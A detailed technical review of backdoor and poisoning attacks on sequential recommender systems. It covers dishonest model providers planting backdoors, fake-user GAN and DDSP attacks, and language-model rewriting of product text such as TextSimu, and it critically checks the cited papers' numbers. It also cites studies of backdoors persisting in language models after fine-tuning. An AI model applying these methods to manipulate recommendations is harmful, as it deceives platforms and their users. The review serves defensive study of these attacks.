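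All these multiples are calculated from baselines close to zero, which the paper rounds to one or two significant digits. A clean HIT@5 reported as 0.002 could be anything from 0.0015 to 0.0025, so a reported 325-fold increase could be between 260-fold and 430-fold. The number of targets per recommendation list is easier to interpret. Without an attack, a CIKM user would find one of the 300 targets in about one of every 80 ten-item lists. After the replacement attack, every list contained four.

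### How visible the attack is

The paper argues that the attacks are hard to notice for two reasons. The first is that the attacked model was about six to eight times as accurate, on all measures, as a model trained only on the platform's data. A platform with five or six clicks per user would therefore gain a great deal by adopting it, and has no clean version of the same model for comparison. This is a convincing explanation of why a small platform might accept a manipulated model. However, Wu and colleagues note only that attacks generally reduce accuracy, and do not report how much less accurate the attacked model was than the clean one.

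The second reason is that the prompt attack mostly leaves users outside the target group unaffected. A tester who averages over all users would see a weaker effect, but one who looks at the group separately would find it easily. On AliEC with the provider's prompts, the other 108,700 items together got only about a tenth of one place in each list, on average. The model could hardly ever have shown users in their twenties the product they clicked on next, so its accuracy for them must have been very poor.

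With the platform's own prompts the attack is less extreme, but four or five in every ten recommendation slots still go to less than 0.3 per cent of the catalogue. Counting the recommended items would reveal this concentration if the tester counted by group. Single targets are harder to spot because each reached only 1.3 to 1.6 per cent of the group, and a popular product can easily reach more. This may help explain why a detector that Wu and colleagues built from item-level hit rates missed most of the targets.

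An attacker with a single product would leave less of a trace, because the provider would alter answers in only one category and most users' lists would probably stay the same. How well the attack would work with one target is unknown, because Wu and colleagues did not vary the number of targets or the replacement rate, although they mention that a provider could lower the rate to preserve accuracy.

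### Whether fine-tuning removes the attack

Wu and colleagues conclude from the attack on all users that fine-tuning is "a relatively good defense mechanism". Their four results for HIT@5 do not agree:

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, CIKM | 0.649 | 0.456 | −30% |
| All users, AliEC | 0.789 | 0.639 | −19% |
| Men, CIKM | 0.755 | 0.033 | −96% |
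| Aged 20 to 30, AliEC | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0% |

A platform could not rely on this defence. It nearly eliminated only the attack on men in CIKM, and even there the exposure was about 16 times that of the clean model. It had no effect on the attack on the AliEC age group. The favourable verdict was based on the two attacks on all users, but the targets still held roughly three out of ten places in one and four out of ten in the other.

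The way BPR corrects scores may explain part of the pattern. During fine-tuning, a clean example pushes a target's vector down only if the training procedure draws that target as the negative item:

$$\Delta e_T=-\eta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\hat{x}_i-\hat{x}_T)\bigr)\,h$$

where i is the item that the user really chose. *ReChorus* draws one negative per example by default, and the published commands do not change this setting. With 200,000 clicks and 130,000 items, each CIKM target would come up as a negative about one and a half times per pass through the data. On AliEC, with 30,000 clicks and 109,000 items, it would come up about once in four passes. Fine-tuning also changes the attention layers and lifts competing items, so this is only part of the story, but it fits the weaker effect on AliEC in both kinds of attack. It does not explain why, within CIKM, the group attack collapsed and the attack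 on all users mostly survived. The paper does not give the number of passes, which may have differed between the runs.

The learning rate adds to the doubt. The paper gives 10⁻⁵ for fine-tuning, a tenth of the provider's rate, but the fine-tuning command that Wu and colleagues published sets 10⁻⁴. The paper doesn't compare different learning rates. The commands for the replacement attack also set the replacement rate to 0.0, while the paper gives 0.5. Running the published commands unchanged may therefore not reproduce the paper's results.

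Research on other kinds of model suggests that the learning rate used in fine-tuning strongly affects whether a backdoor survives. *BaDExpert* (2023), a study of image classifiers, found that fine-tuning on clean data weakens a backdoor most at a learning rate so high that accuracy drops to almost zero in the first one or two passes and then recovers. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) compares four rates for a defence that includes fine-tuning, also on images. A rate of 0.01 worked best overall. At 0.001 the model was more accurate but some strong backdoors survived, and at 0.1 accuracy suffered badly. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that in a language model with eight billion parameters, training that removed one known backdoor also weakened others, and that this side effect grew steadily with the learning rate.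 The specific rates do not carry over to SASRec, but in all three studies low rates tended to leave backdoors in place, and platforms use low rates to keep what the provider's model has learned.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) illustrates this conflict with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that had a backdoor in judging the sentiment of film reviews. The experimenters then trained the model on programming and mathematics. Updating all the weights cut the backdoor's success rate to 67 per cent but also lowered accuracy on the reviews to 81 per cent. Mixing clean review data into the training raised accuracy to 88 per cent but returned the backdoor's success rate to 100 per cent. Freezing some of the parameters also preserved both the accuracy and the backdoor.

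There is also reason to expect fine-tuning to work better on recommenders. Image backdoors usually depend on an artificial mark that never appears in clean data. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) explains that such models stay in a "backdoor region" because fine-tuning reduces only the errors on clean data, which does not push the model to change its hidden behaviour. The replacement attack, in contrast, distorts the rankings of ordinary users, so every clean example in which a target outranks the true item contains an error that fine-tuning can correct. A platform with plenty of data and a higher learning rate might therefore remove the attack, but nobody seems to have tested this.

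The same property could help the attack survive distillation, in which some platforms train a small model to imitate a large one. A conventional image backdoor rarely passes to the small model, because the data used for distillation doesn't contain the mark. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) describes an image backdoor that did pass to the small model, because it relies on features that clean pictures also contain. A replacement attack alters scores for ordinary histories, so a platform that distils the provider's recommender would probably copy the bias.

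Wu and colleagues tested fine-tuning only against the replacement attack. They neither fine-tuned the weights from the prompt attack nor ran those weights without prompts, so their results don't show whether either choice would protect a platform.

### Limits and later work

The experiment favoured the attacker. The provider's and platform's data came from the same shop and differed mainly in how active the users were. Two separate companies would also differ in customers, seasons and prices. The attack also depends on a shared catalogue, because it works by moving the vectors of particular item IDs. In a text-based recommender like UniSRec, the provider would have to distort the encoder or the layers after it, and products with similar descriptions would probably rise in the rankings along with the target.

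All the results come from one architecture, SASRec. The published commands give it one attention layer and one head, which makes it smaller than the standard two-block version. Wu and colleagues compared their attacks only with each other because, they argue, earlier attacks assume a different setting. That is reasonable for a first study, but it leaves open whether simpler tampering, such as directly enlarging the targets' vectors, would work as well.

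No independent replication on recommenders seems to have appeared by October 2026. Later work also targets chosen users but assumes the attacker is an outsider. *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that most of its target users saw the promoted items in their top ten, with little loss in overall quality. *Phantom Subgroup Poisoning* (2025) deals with federated recommenders, in which users' devices train a shared model together. Malicious devices send manipulated updates that promote an item to one group, such as health supplements to elderly people. Zhang and colleagues' attack uses a popular item in the user's history as its trigger, while the attack in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) uses text in an item's title. None of these attackers supplies the model that a platform then adapts.

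The closest successor comes from computer vision. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, also consider a dishonest provider whose customers freeze the model and train their own prompts, here a learned border around each picture. Their provider simulates the customer's prompt-tuning too, but repeats the process. It trains a prompt on the frozen model, then trains the model with that prompt fixed, and alternates between the two, so the simulated prompts keep up with the changing model. In the second phase it minimises a weighted sum of three losses,

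$$\ell=\gamma\,\ell_{\text{trigger}}+\beta\,\ell_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{pre-training}}$$

The first makes the model misclassify pictures that carry the trigger, and the other two preserve accuracy on the customer's task and on the original one. The attack succeeded on 98.7 per cent of triggered pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It also worked when the customer used a different form of prompt from the one in the simulation. Wu and colleagues do not report testing this variation.

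The backdoor in *BadBone* needs both a trained prompt and the trigger. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that without a prompt, pictures containing the trigger fooled the model in only 0.10 per cent of cases in one test, the same rate as for a clean model. A customer who checks such a model before adapting it would find nothing wrong. The article adds that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

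In Yang and colleagues' attack, the provider needs stand-in data that resemble the customer's. Help Net Security reports that in one case where the two differed widely, the trigger still worked but the adapted model was nearly useless at its real task, which a customer would notice. Wu and colleagues did not face this problem because their provider simulated the platform with users of the same shop.

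## Fake users in the pre-training data

A dishonest provider can rewrite the answers in real people's histories. An outsider who can only open accounts has far less power, but may still affect many platforms at once if an honest provider trains on data from a service where anyone can register. The outsider opens accounts on that service and clicks on chosen items. The provider collects the fake histories along with the real ones, pre-trains a model on both and releases it to platforms that the outsider may never have visited.

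In *Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used fake users to attack the pre-training stage. They report that a tiny number of fake users got a target item recommended thousands of times more often. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model's architecture or parameters and sent it no queries. Most later work on fake users studies ordinary training, in which a platform trains a recommender on the poisoned data and uses it on its own service. There is therefore more evidence that fake users can distort a model than that the distortion carries over when a second company uses that model.

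### What a fake history teaches the model

Suppose again that the target item is a camping lantern. A fake account buys a tent, a sleeping bag, a stove and then the lantern. Under next-item prediction, this history becomes a training example whose answer is the lantern. As with a swapped answer, training on it raises the lantern's score for real customers with similar histories.

Contrastive pre-training gives the same history a second way to promote the lantern. The provider pairs the history with an altered copy. If that copy lacks the lantern, the model learns to represent a camper's history similarly with or without it, which pulls the lantern's vector towards those of other camping gear. Models like SASRec use the same item vectors to encode histories and score candidates, so this should also raise the lantern's score for campers.

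The number of fake purchases matters less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues compared several attacks on three Amazon datasets, each time promoting one unpopular product with fake accounts equal to 1 per cent of the real users. Their beauty dataset has 22,363 users and 12,101 products, and the average product appears about 16 times. If 224 fake accounts (1 per cent) each buy the target product once, it becomes one of the more frequently bought products in the dataset.

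Yet when the fake accounts filled the rest of their histories with random products, the target reached the top ten of only 0.01 per cent of SASRec's users, the same as without an attack. Surrounding the target with popular products raised this to 0.03 per cent, and the method of Wang, Liu and colleagues raised it to 2.45 per cent. All three attacks used the same number of accounts, so most of the difference must come from which items surround the target and in what order. A random history has a summary unlike that of any real customer, so raising the target's score for random histories does little to raise it for real ones.

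### How the attacker generates believable histories

Wang, Liu and colleagues generate the histories with a generative adversarial network (GAN). According to Zhao and colleagues, the GAN creates fake sequences, and the attacker sets the target item as the label, the answer that the model should predict. This guarantees that the target appears in each history.

A GAN consists of two neural networks with opposite goals. The generator G produces fake histories, and the discriminator D receives a mixture of real and fake ones and estimates the probability that each is real. In the standard form, they train on

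$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}[\ln D(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim G}[\ln(1-D(s))]$$

The discriminator raises this value by distinguishing the two kinds of history, and the generator lowers it by producing histories that the discriminator classifies as real. When generating photographs, a generator can make a pixel slightly darker and check whether the discriminator's estimate improves, but it cannot make a similarly small change to an item in a shopping history, such as a tent. SeqGAN, a 2017 design that Wang, Liu and colleagues cite, solves this problem by treating each choice of item as an action and the discriminator's estimate as a reward. The generator then learns by trial and error which choices make a history more convincing.

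Realistic fake accounts are harder to detect, and the model represents their histories much as it does those of real customers. The attacker needs real histories to imitate, but Zhao and colleagues note that sites such as Amazon and eBay publish reviews and ratings that reveal part of what many customers bought. Earlier attacks on sequential recommenders needed more than this public data. Zhao and colleagues criticise one, LOKI, for assuming access to all user interactions, and another for repeatedly querying the victim model to build a copy of it, which makes discovery more likely.

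An outsider may not know a provider's architecture, so an attack that does not depend on a particular surrogate model is especially useful. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the GAN method is such an attack. Its success was similar on SASRec and CL4SRec, a sequential recommender with contrastive learning: 2.5 and 2.7 per cent respectively on beauty products, 2.9 and 3.3 on sports goods, and 4.3 and 4.1 on toys. Their own attack, DDSP, was weaker on CL4SRec than on SASRec in all three datasets.

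### How many users "thousands of times" means

A multiple is hard to interpret without the starting rate. Zhao and colleagues' comparison gives both for the GAN attack, although the models they attacked had no separate pre-training stage. The table shows how many real users had the target item in their top ten, calculated by multiplying the published shares by the size of each dataset.

| Dataset and victim | Fake accounts | Before | After | Increase |
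|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, SASRec | 224 | 0.01%, about 2 users | 2.45%, about 550 users | 245-fold |
| Beauty, CL4SRec | 224 | close to 0 | 2.67%, about 600 users | undefined |
| Sports, SASRec | 356 | 0.03%, about 11 users | 2.87%, about 1,020 users | 96-fold |
| Sports, CL4SRec | 356 | 0.06%, about 21 users | 3.27%, about 1,160 users | 55-fold |
| Toys, SASRec | 194 | 0.02%, about 4 users | 4.30%, about 830 users | 215-fold |
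| Toys, CL4SRec | 194 | 0.05%, about 10 users | 4.06%, about 790 users | 81-fold |

All of these increases are less than 1,000-fold. The largest is also the least certain, because the published 0.01 per cent is rounded and could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015 per cent, so the true increase is between about 160-fold and 490-fold.

The original claim could still be true. A thousandfold increase that ends at 550 users has to start at about half a user, and an average over several runs or target items can easily be that low. But the claim can only hold for items that the recommender hardly ever showed. If all products in the beauty dataset appeared equally often, each would be in the top ten of 0.083 per cent of users. A thousandfold increase would put a product in the top ten of 83 per cent of users, and a twelve-hundredfold increase would put it in the top ten of nearly all of them.

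The number of real users reached per fake account is a more useful measure. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, each fake account put the target item into the top tens of roughly two to four real users. That may be worthwhile for a seller who can register accounts cheaply, especially since an item in the top ten stays there until the platform retrains its model. But the attack falls far short of taking over the recommender, because more than 95 per cent of users never saw the target in their top ten.

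The attack also had little control over where in the list the target appeared. Dividing NDCG@10 by HIT@10 gives the average credit per hit, which would be 0.45 if the target were equally likely to be in any of the ten places. For the GAN attack on SASRec, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.48. For the stronger version of DDSP, it was between 0.55 and 0.57, so its targets tended to appear nearer the top, where people are more likely to see them.

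### How InfoNCE spreads vectors apart

Some researchers think that contrastive learning itself makes a recommender easier to poison. Their argument starts from the InfoNCE loss. For a history with vector z, a matching vector z⁺ (such as that of its altered copy) and the vectors z_k of everything in the comparison, including the match, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\frac{\exp(z\cdot z^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(z\cdot z_k/\tau)}=-\frac{z\cdot z^{+}}{\tau}+\ln\sum_k\exp(z\cdot z_k/\tau)$$

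The vectors usually have length one, so each product measures how closely two of them point in the same direction. The temperature τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences. The first term on the right pulls matching vectors together, and the second pushes the vector away from all the others, most strongly from those nearby. At a temperature of 0.2, the second term pushes a history with a similarity of 0.5 about 20 times as hard as one with a similarity of −0.1.

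An example with four histories, each represented by a vector on a circle, shows the overall effect. Each history's copy has the same vector as the original, so the first term cannot improve. The loss for each history is ln 4, or 1.39, if all four vectors point in the same direction, but only 0.013 if they point north, east, south and west. Training therefore spreads the vectors around the circle, even if most of the users like the same few popular products.

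The singular values of the table of vectors are a standard measure of this spread. Each one measures how far the vectors extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. When the four histories all point north, the singular values are 2 and 0, because the vectors all lie along one line. When they point in four directions, both values are √2. The closer together the singular values are, the more evenly the vectors use the available space.

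Spreading user vectors evenly could help an obscure item get recommended. In an ordinary recommender, many users' vectors point roughly towards the bestsellers, so those items fill most of the recommendation lists. When training drives the vectors apart, no small group of bestsellers suits every user, and places open up for less popular items. A few fake histories may then be enough to move the target item into one of those places.

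CLeaR, a 2024 attack, deliberately exploits this. It chooses fake histories to raise the target's scores and smooth the singular values, so that the poisoned model spreads its vectors even more than it would with InfoNCE alone. The CLeaR paper reports that contrastive recommenders are more susceptible than others to attacks that promote individual items. It studies graph recommenders, which learn from the network of users and items and ignore the order of purchases, and it poisons ordinary training.

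The argument also has a weakness, because the target has only one vector, which cannot be close to users whose vectors point in all directions. If most user vectors point the same way, an attacker who pushes the target in that direction reaches nearly all of those users. Spreading the vectors out makes it easier for the target to enter some users' recommendation lists but harder to enter most of them, so experiments are needed to tell whether it helps the attacker overall.

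### Whether contrastive recommenders are easier to poison

Results on sequential models give the idea little support. Zhao and colleagues attacked both SASRec and CL4SRec, which adds contrastive learning to a similar model. CLeaR should do better on CL4SRec if the theory carries over. It did worse on all three datasets:

| HIT@10 of the target | SASRec | CL4SRec |
|---|---|---|
| CLeaR, beauty | 3.51% | 0.34% |
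| CLeaR, sports | 2.98% | 1.85% |
| CLeaR, toys | 2.26% | 1.97% |
| GAN attack, beauty | 2.45% | 2.67% |
| GAN attack, sports | 2.87% | 3.27% |
| GAN attack, toys | 4.30% | 4.06% |

All the attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested, including both versions of DDSP, gave the target more exposure on CL4SRec than on SASRec in only 4 of 21 comparisons. In two of those four, the attack surrounded the target with popular items, and both models showed the target to fewer than one user in a thousand. Transfer may explain part of this, since an attack designed on SASRec suits SASRec, but it cannot explain why the random attack, which uses no surrogate, also failed to do better on CL4SRec.

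The way a provider selects the wrong answers may matter more than whether it uses a contrastive loss. In one of UniSRec's pre-training tasks, the wrong answers for each history are the next items of the other histories in the batch. If 1 per cent of the histories end with the lantern, a batch of 256 contains two or three of them on average, and the lantern is among the wrong answers for a real customer's history about nine times out of ten. This happens more often as the attacker adds more accounts. SASRec's training draws its wrong answers at random from the whole catalogue, so in a shop with 12,000 products, any one draw is very unlikely to be the lantern. By this reasoning, UniSRec's version of InfoNCE should resist fake users better than SASRec's losses, but nobody seems to have tested this.

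In the experiments on sequential recommenders, models with and without a contrastive loss were both vulnerable to attack, and the dataset and type of attack affected the outcome more than the loss did. For an assessor, a contrastive loss is therefore weak evidence that a sequential recommender is vulnerable.

### Promoting an item without damaging accuracy

An honest provider measures accuracy before releasing a model, so it may not release one if an attack has made the recommendations noticeably worse. Zhao and colleagues designed DDSP to avoid this problem. Like the attacks in the tables above, it poisons ordinary training. The attacker alternates between generating fake histories and retraining the surrogate on both real and fake histories.

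DDSP differs from earlier attacks in how it trains the surrogate. A common attack loss compares the target t with each item i in a user's current top list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\sum_{u}\sum_{i}g(\hat{y}_{ui}-\hat{y}_{ut}),\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

Here ŷ is the surrogate's score and b sets the width of the curve. Reducing this loss moves the target towards the user and moves the user's favourite items away by the same amount. It pushes hardest when the two scores are equal and continues after the target has overtaken the favourites. The surrogate then recommends poorly, and fake histories based on its recommendations teach the victim the same mistakes. DDSP replaces this loss with the squared difference:

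$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDSP}}=\sum_{u}\sum_{i}(\hat{y}_{ui}-\hat{y}_{ut})^{2}$$

The squared loss has no further effect once the target scores as well as the favourites. An unpopular target starts far below them, and until it catches up, the squared loss lowers the favourites' scores as it raises the target's. Zhao and colleagues' own formulas show this, so their claim that the loss promotes both at once is not quite right. The ordinary recommendation loss, which DDSP trains with at the same time, has to keep the favourites' scores up. A third term, of the same form as InfoNCE, moves the target's vector towards the favourites and away from everything else.

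To generate a fake history, DDSP starts with a random item, asks the surrogate for recommendations, picks one and repeats. Left alone, a surrogate trained to favour the target would recommend it again and again, and a history with the same lantern twenty times is easy to spot. DDSP therefore never uses an item twice in one history and scores each partial history by

$$r(s)=\frac{1-\lambda}{|s|}\sum_{i\in s}\hat{y}_{ui}+\lambda f_{\text{div}}(s)$$

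where f_div is the average distance between the vectors of the items in the history and λ sets the weight of variety. The greedy version keeps only the best item at each step, while the beam version keeps several partial histories and chooses among them at the end. Variety also links the target to more kinds of product. With the greedy version on SASRec, it raised HIT@10 from 3.3 to 4.0 per cent on beauty products and from 4.6 to 5.5 on sports goods. On toys the effect is unclear, because the paper gives the complete attack 4.4 per cent in one table and 4.0 in another, against 4.1 without variety.

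The next table shows how often the recommenders still placed the user's true next item in the top ten, in per cent:

| Dataset and victim | No attack | Random histories | GAN attack | DDSP, greedy | DDSP, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, SASRec | 7.70 | 7.30 | 7.11 | 7.44 | 7.32 |
| Beauty, CL4SRec | 7.56 | 7.27 | 3.72 | 7.42 | 7.33 |
| Sports, SASRec | 3.68 | 3.50 | 3.59 | 3.63 | 3.55 |
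| Sports, CL4SRec | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| Toys, SASRec | 8.33 | 8.01 | 8.25 | 8.25 | 8.17 |
| Toys, CL4SRec | 8.27 | 7.98 | 7.97 | 8.08 | 8.00 |

DDSP reduced the original accuracy by at most 5 per cent. The greedy version usually reduced it least, while the beam version usually promoted the target most, so the two advantages the paper claims for DDSP belong to different versions. The improvement over the GAN attack is also less consistent than the paper suggests. On SASRec, the GAN attack reduced accuracy less than the beam version did for sports goods and toys. For toys, it also put the target into the top 20 of more users, 8.1 per cent compared with 7.3 per cent for the beam version.

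On beauty products, the GAN attack halved CL4SRec's accuracy, a drop any provider would notice. It had no similar effect in the other five tests, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain the drop. The attack may sometimes destabilise contrastive training, or something may have gone wrong in this experiment.

Random histories promoted nothing, yet they reduced accuracy more than the beam version of DDSP in all six cases. This is because random histories add noise to the training data, while histories that resemble real ones contain mostly correct patterns. An accuracy check is therefore more likely to detect a crude, ineffective attack than a careful, effective one. The provider also rarely has a version trained on clean data for comparison, and a loss of 2 or 3 per cent could have many causes other than an attack.

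### How many accounts the attacker needs

Faking 1 per cent of users takes 200 accounts in a shop with 20,000 customers, but far more in a provider's pre-training dataset. Hou and colleagues pre-trained UniSRec on 1.36 million histories, so 1 per cent would mean 13,600 accounts, each with a plausible sequence of purchases. If the provider combines data from several services and the attacker can register on only one, all the fake accounts have to be on that service, where they make up much more than 1 per cent of the users.

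IndirectAD, an attack by Mao and colleagues, shows how an attacker might succeed with fewer fake users. It first promotes an item that is easy to recommend because it suits the intended users, then makes the target item appear together with it so that the target benefits from its popularity. The attack had an effect with fake accounts equal to 0.05 per cent of users, which would be 680 accounts in UniSRec's data. Mao and colleagues poisoned the ordinary training of non-sequential recommenders. The attack should also suit sequential models, which learn directly which items follow others, but this is a conjecture.

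When Zhao and colleagues raised the share of fake users from 1 to 3 per cent, the target's exposure rose and the recommender's accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues also inject fake histories, but they design them to exploit how generative recommenders produce item codes.

*Potent but Stealthy* (2025) argues that creating many fake accounts is often impractical and presents CREAT, which alters the histories of real users instead. This approach, called profile pollution, requires access to other people's accounts or browsers. CREAT uses reinforcement learning to choose changes that have a strong effect but leave few traces. It is more relevant to sequential recommenders in general than to attacks that put fake users in pre-training data, because someone who can only register new accounts could not carry it out, and it does not depend on a platform using a provider's pre-trained model.

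### From the provider's model to the platform's users

Fake users are in a much weaker position than a dishonest provider. Wu and colleagues' provider replaced the true answer in half of the training examples for which a suitable target existed. If each of the 224 fake accounts in Zhao and colleagues' beauty dataset buys the target once, the target is the answer in about one training example in 800. Real customers' histories also remain intact, so the target has to compete with every other product for their attention. Wu and colleagues' results therefore suggest a rough upper limit on what fake users could achieve.

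If the platform runs the pre-trained weights unchanged, the fake accounts affect its recommendations to the extent that its users' tastes resemble those of the provider's users. The effect is harder to predict if the platform fine-tunes the model. In a large catalogue, fine-tuning rarely corrects the target item's vector directly, no matter who raised its score. But an item that has only just reached the bottom of some users' top tens can drop out again after a small change. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning removed between 0 and 96 per cent of a much stronger effect, so a weaker one could plausibly survive on one platform and vanish on another.

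Whether an attack carries over from one company to another also depends on the type of item vector. With ID vectors, the platform has to sell the target item under the same ID. With a text-based model such as UniSRec, fake purchases cannot change the frozen text encoder. They can only train the layers above it to link buying a stove with wanting products that have a certain kind of description. A platform with a different catalogue might then recommend lanterns more often, but probably other lanterns in its catalogue as well as the attacker's, which makes the attack less attractive to a single seller.

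The outsider also has to work without feedback. Someone who poisons a platform's own data can watch the recommendations and adjust the accounts after each retraining. In an attack through a provider, the provider may collect the data months before the release, and the accounts have to survive until then. During that time, an honest provider can run fake-user detectors over the data or train the model so that no small group of histories has much influence. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that their attack is challenging for recommendation platforms to detect and defend against. The provider is better placed to do both because it holds the fake histories.

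## Item text and images that exploit a shared encoder

A seller can attack a recommender by editing a product's description or photographs so that the encoder places the product near items that many users like. This requires no fake accounts or access to the model's weights, and it can work even if the model provider is honest and its training data are clean. A frozen public encoder makes the attack easier because the seller can download it and measure how an edit moves the product's vector before publishing the edit.

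### How an edit reaches more users

In recommenders such as UniSRec and MoRec, an item's score is the dot product of h, the summary of a user's history, and z, the item's vector. A new description changes z to z′, so the item's score for each user changes by h·(z′ − z).

Suppose the outdoor shop also sells a work lamp that only electricians buy. Real vectors have dozens or hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. All the vectors below have length one, and an item needs a score of 0.7 to enter a user's top ten.

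| User and vector | Original description (−0.6, 0.8) | Small edit (−0.45, 0.89) | Imitation of a popular camping lantern (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (1, 0) | −0.60 | −0.45 | 0.80 |
| Ben (0.8, 0.6) | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Clara (0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| David (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

With the original description, the lamp appears only in the list of David, the electrician. The small edit raises three scores but doesn't put the lamp in any new lists. With the imitation, the lamp appears in Anna's, Ben's and Clara's lists but drops out of David's, although he was the only one who wanted a work lamp.

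A seller can't see users' vectors but can infer roughly where they point from the bestsellers, because training moves each user's vector, which summarizes their history, closer to the vectors of the items they choose next. In a model that represents items by their text alone, two items with identical descriptions get identical scores for every user. An item that copied a bestseller's description exactly would therefore be recommended as often as the bestseller.

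### Why changing a few words fails

Wang and colleagues first tried existing attacks on UniSRec and MoRec, targeting Amazon beauty products that the models almost never recommended. TextBugger makes small changes to characters and words, and TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms. With either method, the target items' HIT@50 stayed at or below 0.1 per cent.

Both methods come from research on text classifiers, such as programs that sort reviews into positive and negative. An attacker can fool a classifier by pushing a text across the nearest boundary between two classes, but promoting a product requires overtaking thousands of competitors for many different users. A misspelt word changes the text's vector a little, but there is no reason to expect the change to move it towards those users. Wang and colleagues add that the recommender's further processing of the vector tends to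 smooth out such small changes.

Fake users worked better, and the effect grew with their number. In this dataset of 13,952 users, 0.1 per cent is only 14 accounts, which makes it hard to accept Wang and colleagues' view that even this share is unrealistic. The same share of their largest dataset would be 640 accounts. Editing text is cheaper, but the experiment does not show that a determined seller could not create fake users.

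Sellers also write their own item descriptions, so they can replace the whole text. Attackers of classifiers usually have to keep their changes small so that nobody notices them.

### How TextSimu imitates popular items

Wang and colleagues use that freedom in TextSimu, an attack in which language models rewrite the target's description to resemble those of popular products. The attack has four steps.

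1. The attacker collects descriptions of popular items from the platform or from social media. A small language model, Gemma-2B, turns them into vectors, and the attacker keeps the 50 items most similar to the target. The closest one serves as the main text to imitate.
2. An algorithm called TextRank links neighbouring words in these 50 descriptions and picks out the best-connected ones. A language model removes words that are too general, which leaves about 20 keywords.
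3. Five copies of a language model, each with a different persona, rewrite the target's description in the style of the popular item and include the keywords. Another call to the model merges the five versions.
4. The attacker puts the new text on the platform and checks whether the target appears in more recommendations. The personas discuss the result and revise the text, and the cycle repeats until the target does well enough or the attacker reaches a limit.

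Using 50 popular items keeps the text from depending on the appeal of a single bestseller. Choosing similar ones means that the text for a soap is modeled on the text for other soaps, so it still reads like a description of the product.

The last step depends on feedback from the recommender. In the experiments, each recommender trained on data that included the edited text. On a real platform, the attacker would get feedback only after the platform had encoded the new text and perhaps retrained the model, so several rounds could take a long time.

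### How far TextSimu raised obscure products

The table gives the target items' HIT@50 in per cent. "Average item" is 50 divided by the number of items in the catalogue, the value each item would have if all appeared equally often. The comparison includes a rewriting attack that Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024) introduced in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*.

| Dataset and victim | Average item | TextBugger | Copy of a random item's text | Adversarial Text Rewriting | TextSimu |
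|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, MoRec | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 2.81 |
| Beauty, UniSRec | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 3.14 | 5.11 |
| Instruments, MoRec | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 1.61 |
| Instruments, UniSRec | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 2.13 | 5.12 |
| Office, MoRec | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Office, UniSRec | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 1.01 |

TextSimu raised products from almost no exposure to between 5 and 80 times that of an average item. Copying a randomly chosen product's description achieved far less, so the choice of what to imitate matters. Even in TextSimu's best case, the target reached the top 50 items for only about 5 per cent of users, and most people never scroll that far.

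Two other text-based recommenders, ZESRec and Recformer, were also vulnerable. ZESRec's results fell between those of MoRec and UniSRec, and Recformer's were the highest, at 7.4 per cent on beauty products. Wang and colleagues attribute this order to how heavily each model relies on text. Adding fake users who buy random items raised TextSimu's result on UniSRec from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent on beauty products.

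The datasets probably favour the attack. They contain about 1.5 interactions per user for beauty products and 1.6 for instruments, and the office data have fewer interactions than users. A sequential recommender can learn little from such short histories, so the text has an unusually large influence. Readers can't use the paper's NDCG figures to check the results, because some basic bounds don't hold. With one target item, NDCG@50 must lie between 0.18 times HIT@50 and HIT@50 itself, but the published values fall outside that range with or without the paper's scaling factor.

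Wang and colleagues also changed the language model that writes the descriptions. On beauty products, using Llama 3 raised HIT@50 to 6.7 per cent on UniSRec but lowered it slightly, to 2.6 per cent, on MoRec. The paper discusses these results as a comparison of white-box and black-box attacks, but the variable it reports is the model that writes the text, so the results do not show what happens to an edited description when a platform switches to another encoder.

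### Training a language model to write for the ranking

TextSimu treats popularity as a guide to what the recommender favours. Oh and colleagues train a language model on the recommender's scores instead. They first fine-tune a small model, such as OPT-350M, on product descriptions so that it learns how people write about books or electronics. They then train it further with a promotion loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{promotion}}=\sum_u\sum_t\max(R_u-\hat{y}_{ut}+\lambda,\ 0)$$

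where ŷ is the recommender's score for user u and target t, R_u is the highest score of any item for that user, and λ is a small margin. The loss reaches zero once the target has overtaken the user's favourite by the margin, so training doesn't go on raising items that already rank first. The ordinary language-modelling loss, which runs alongside it, keeps the text readable.

In the white-box version, the attacker has the recommender and can calculate how changes in the text affect its scores. Oh and colleagues suggest that platforms could use this version to test their own systems. In the black-box version, the attacker queries the real recommender, trains a surrogate to reproduce its outputs, and uses the surrogate in the promotion loss. In a third version, the attacker shows a larger language model a few descriptions written by the fine-tuned model and asks it to write in the same style.

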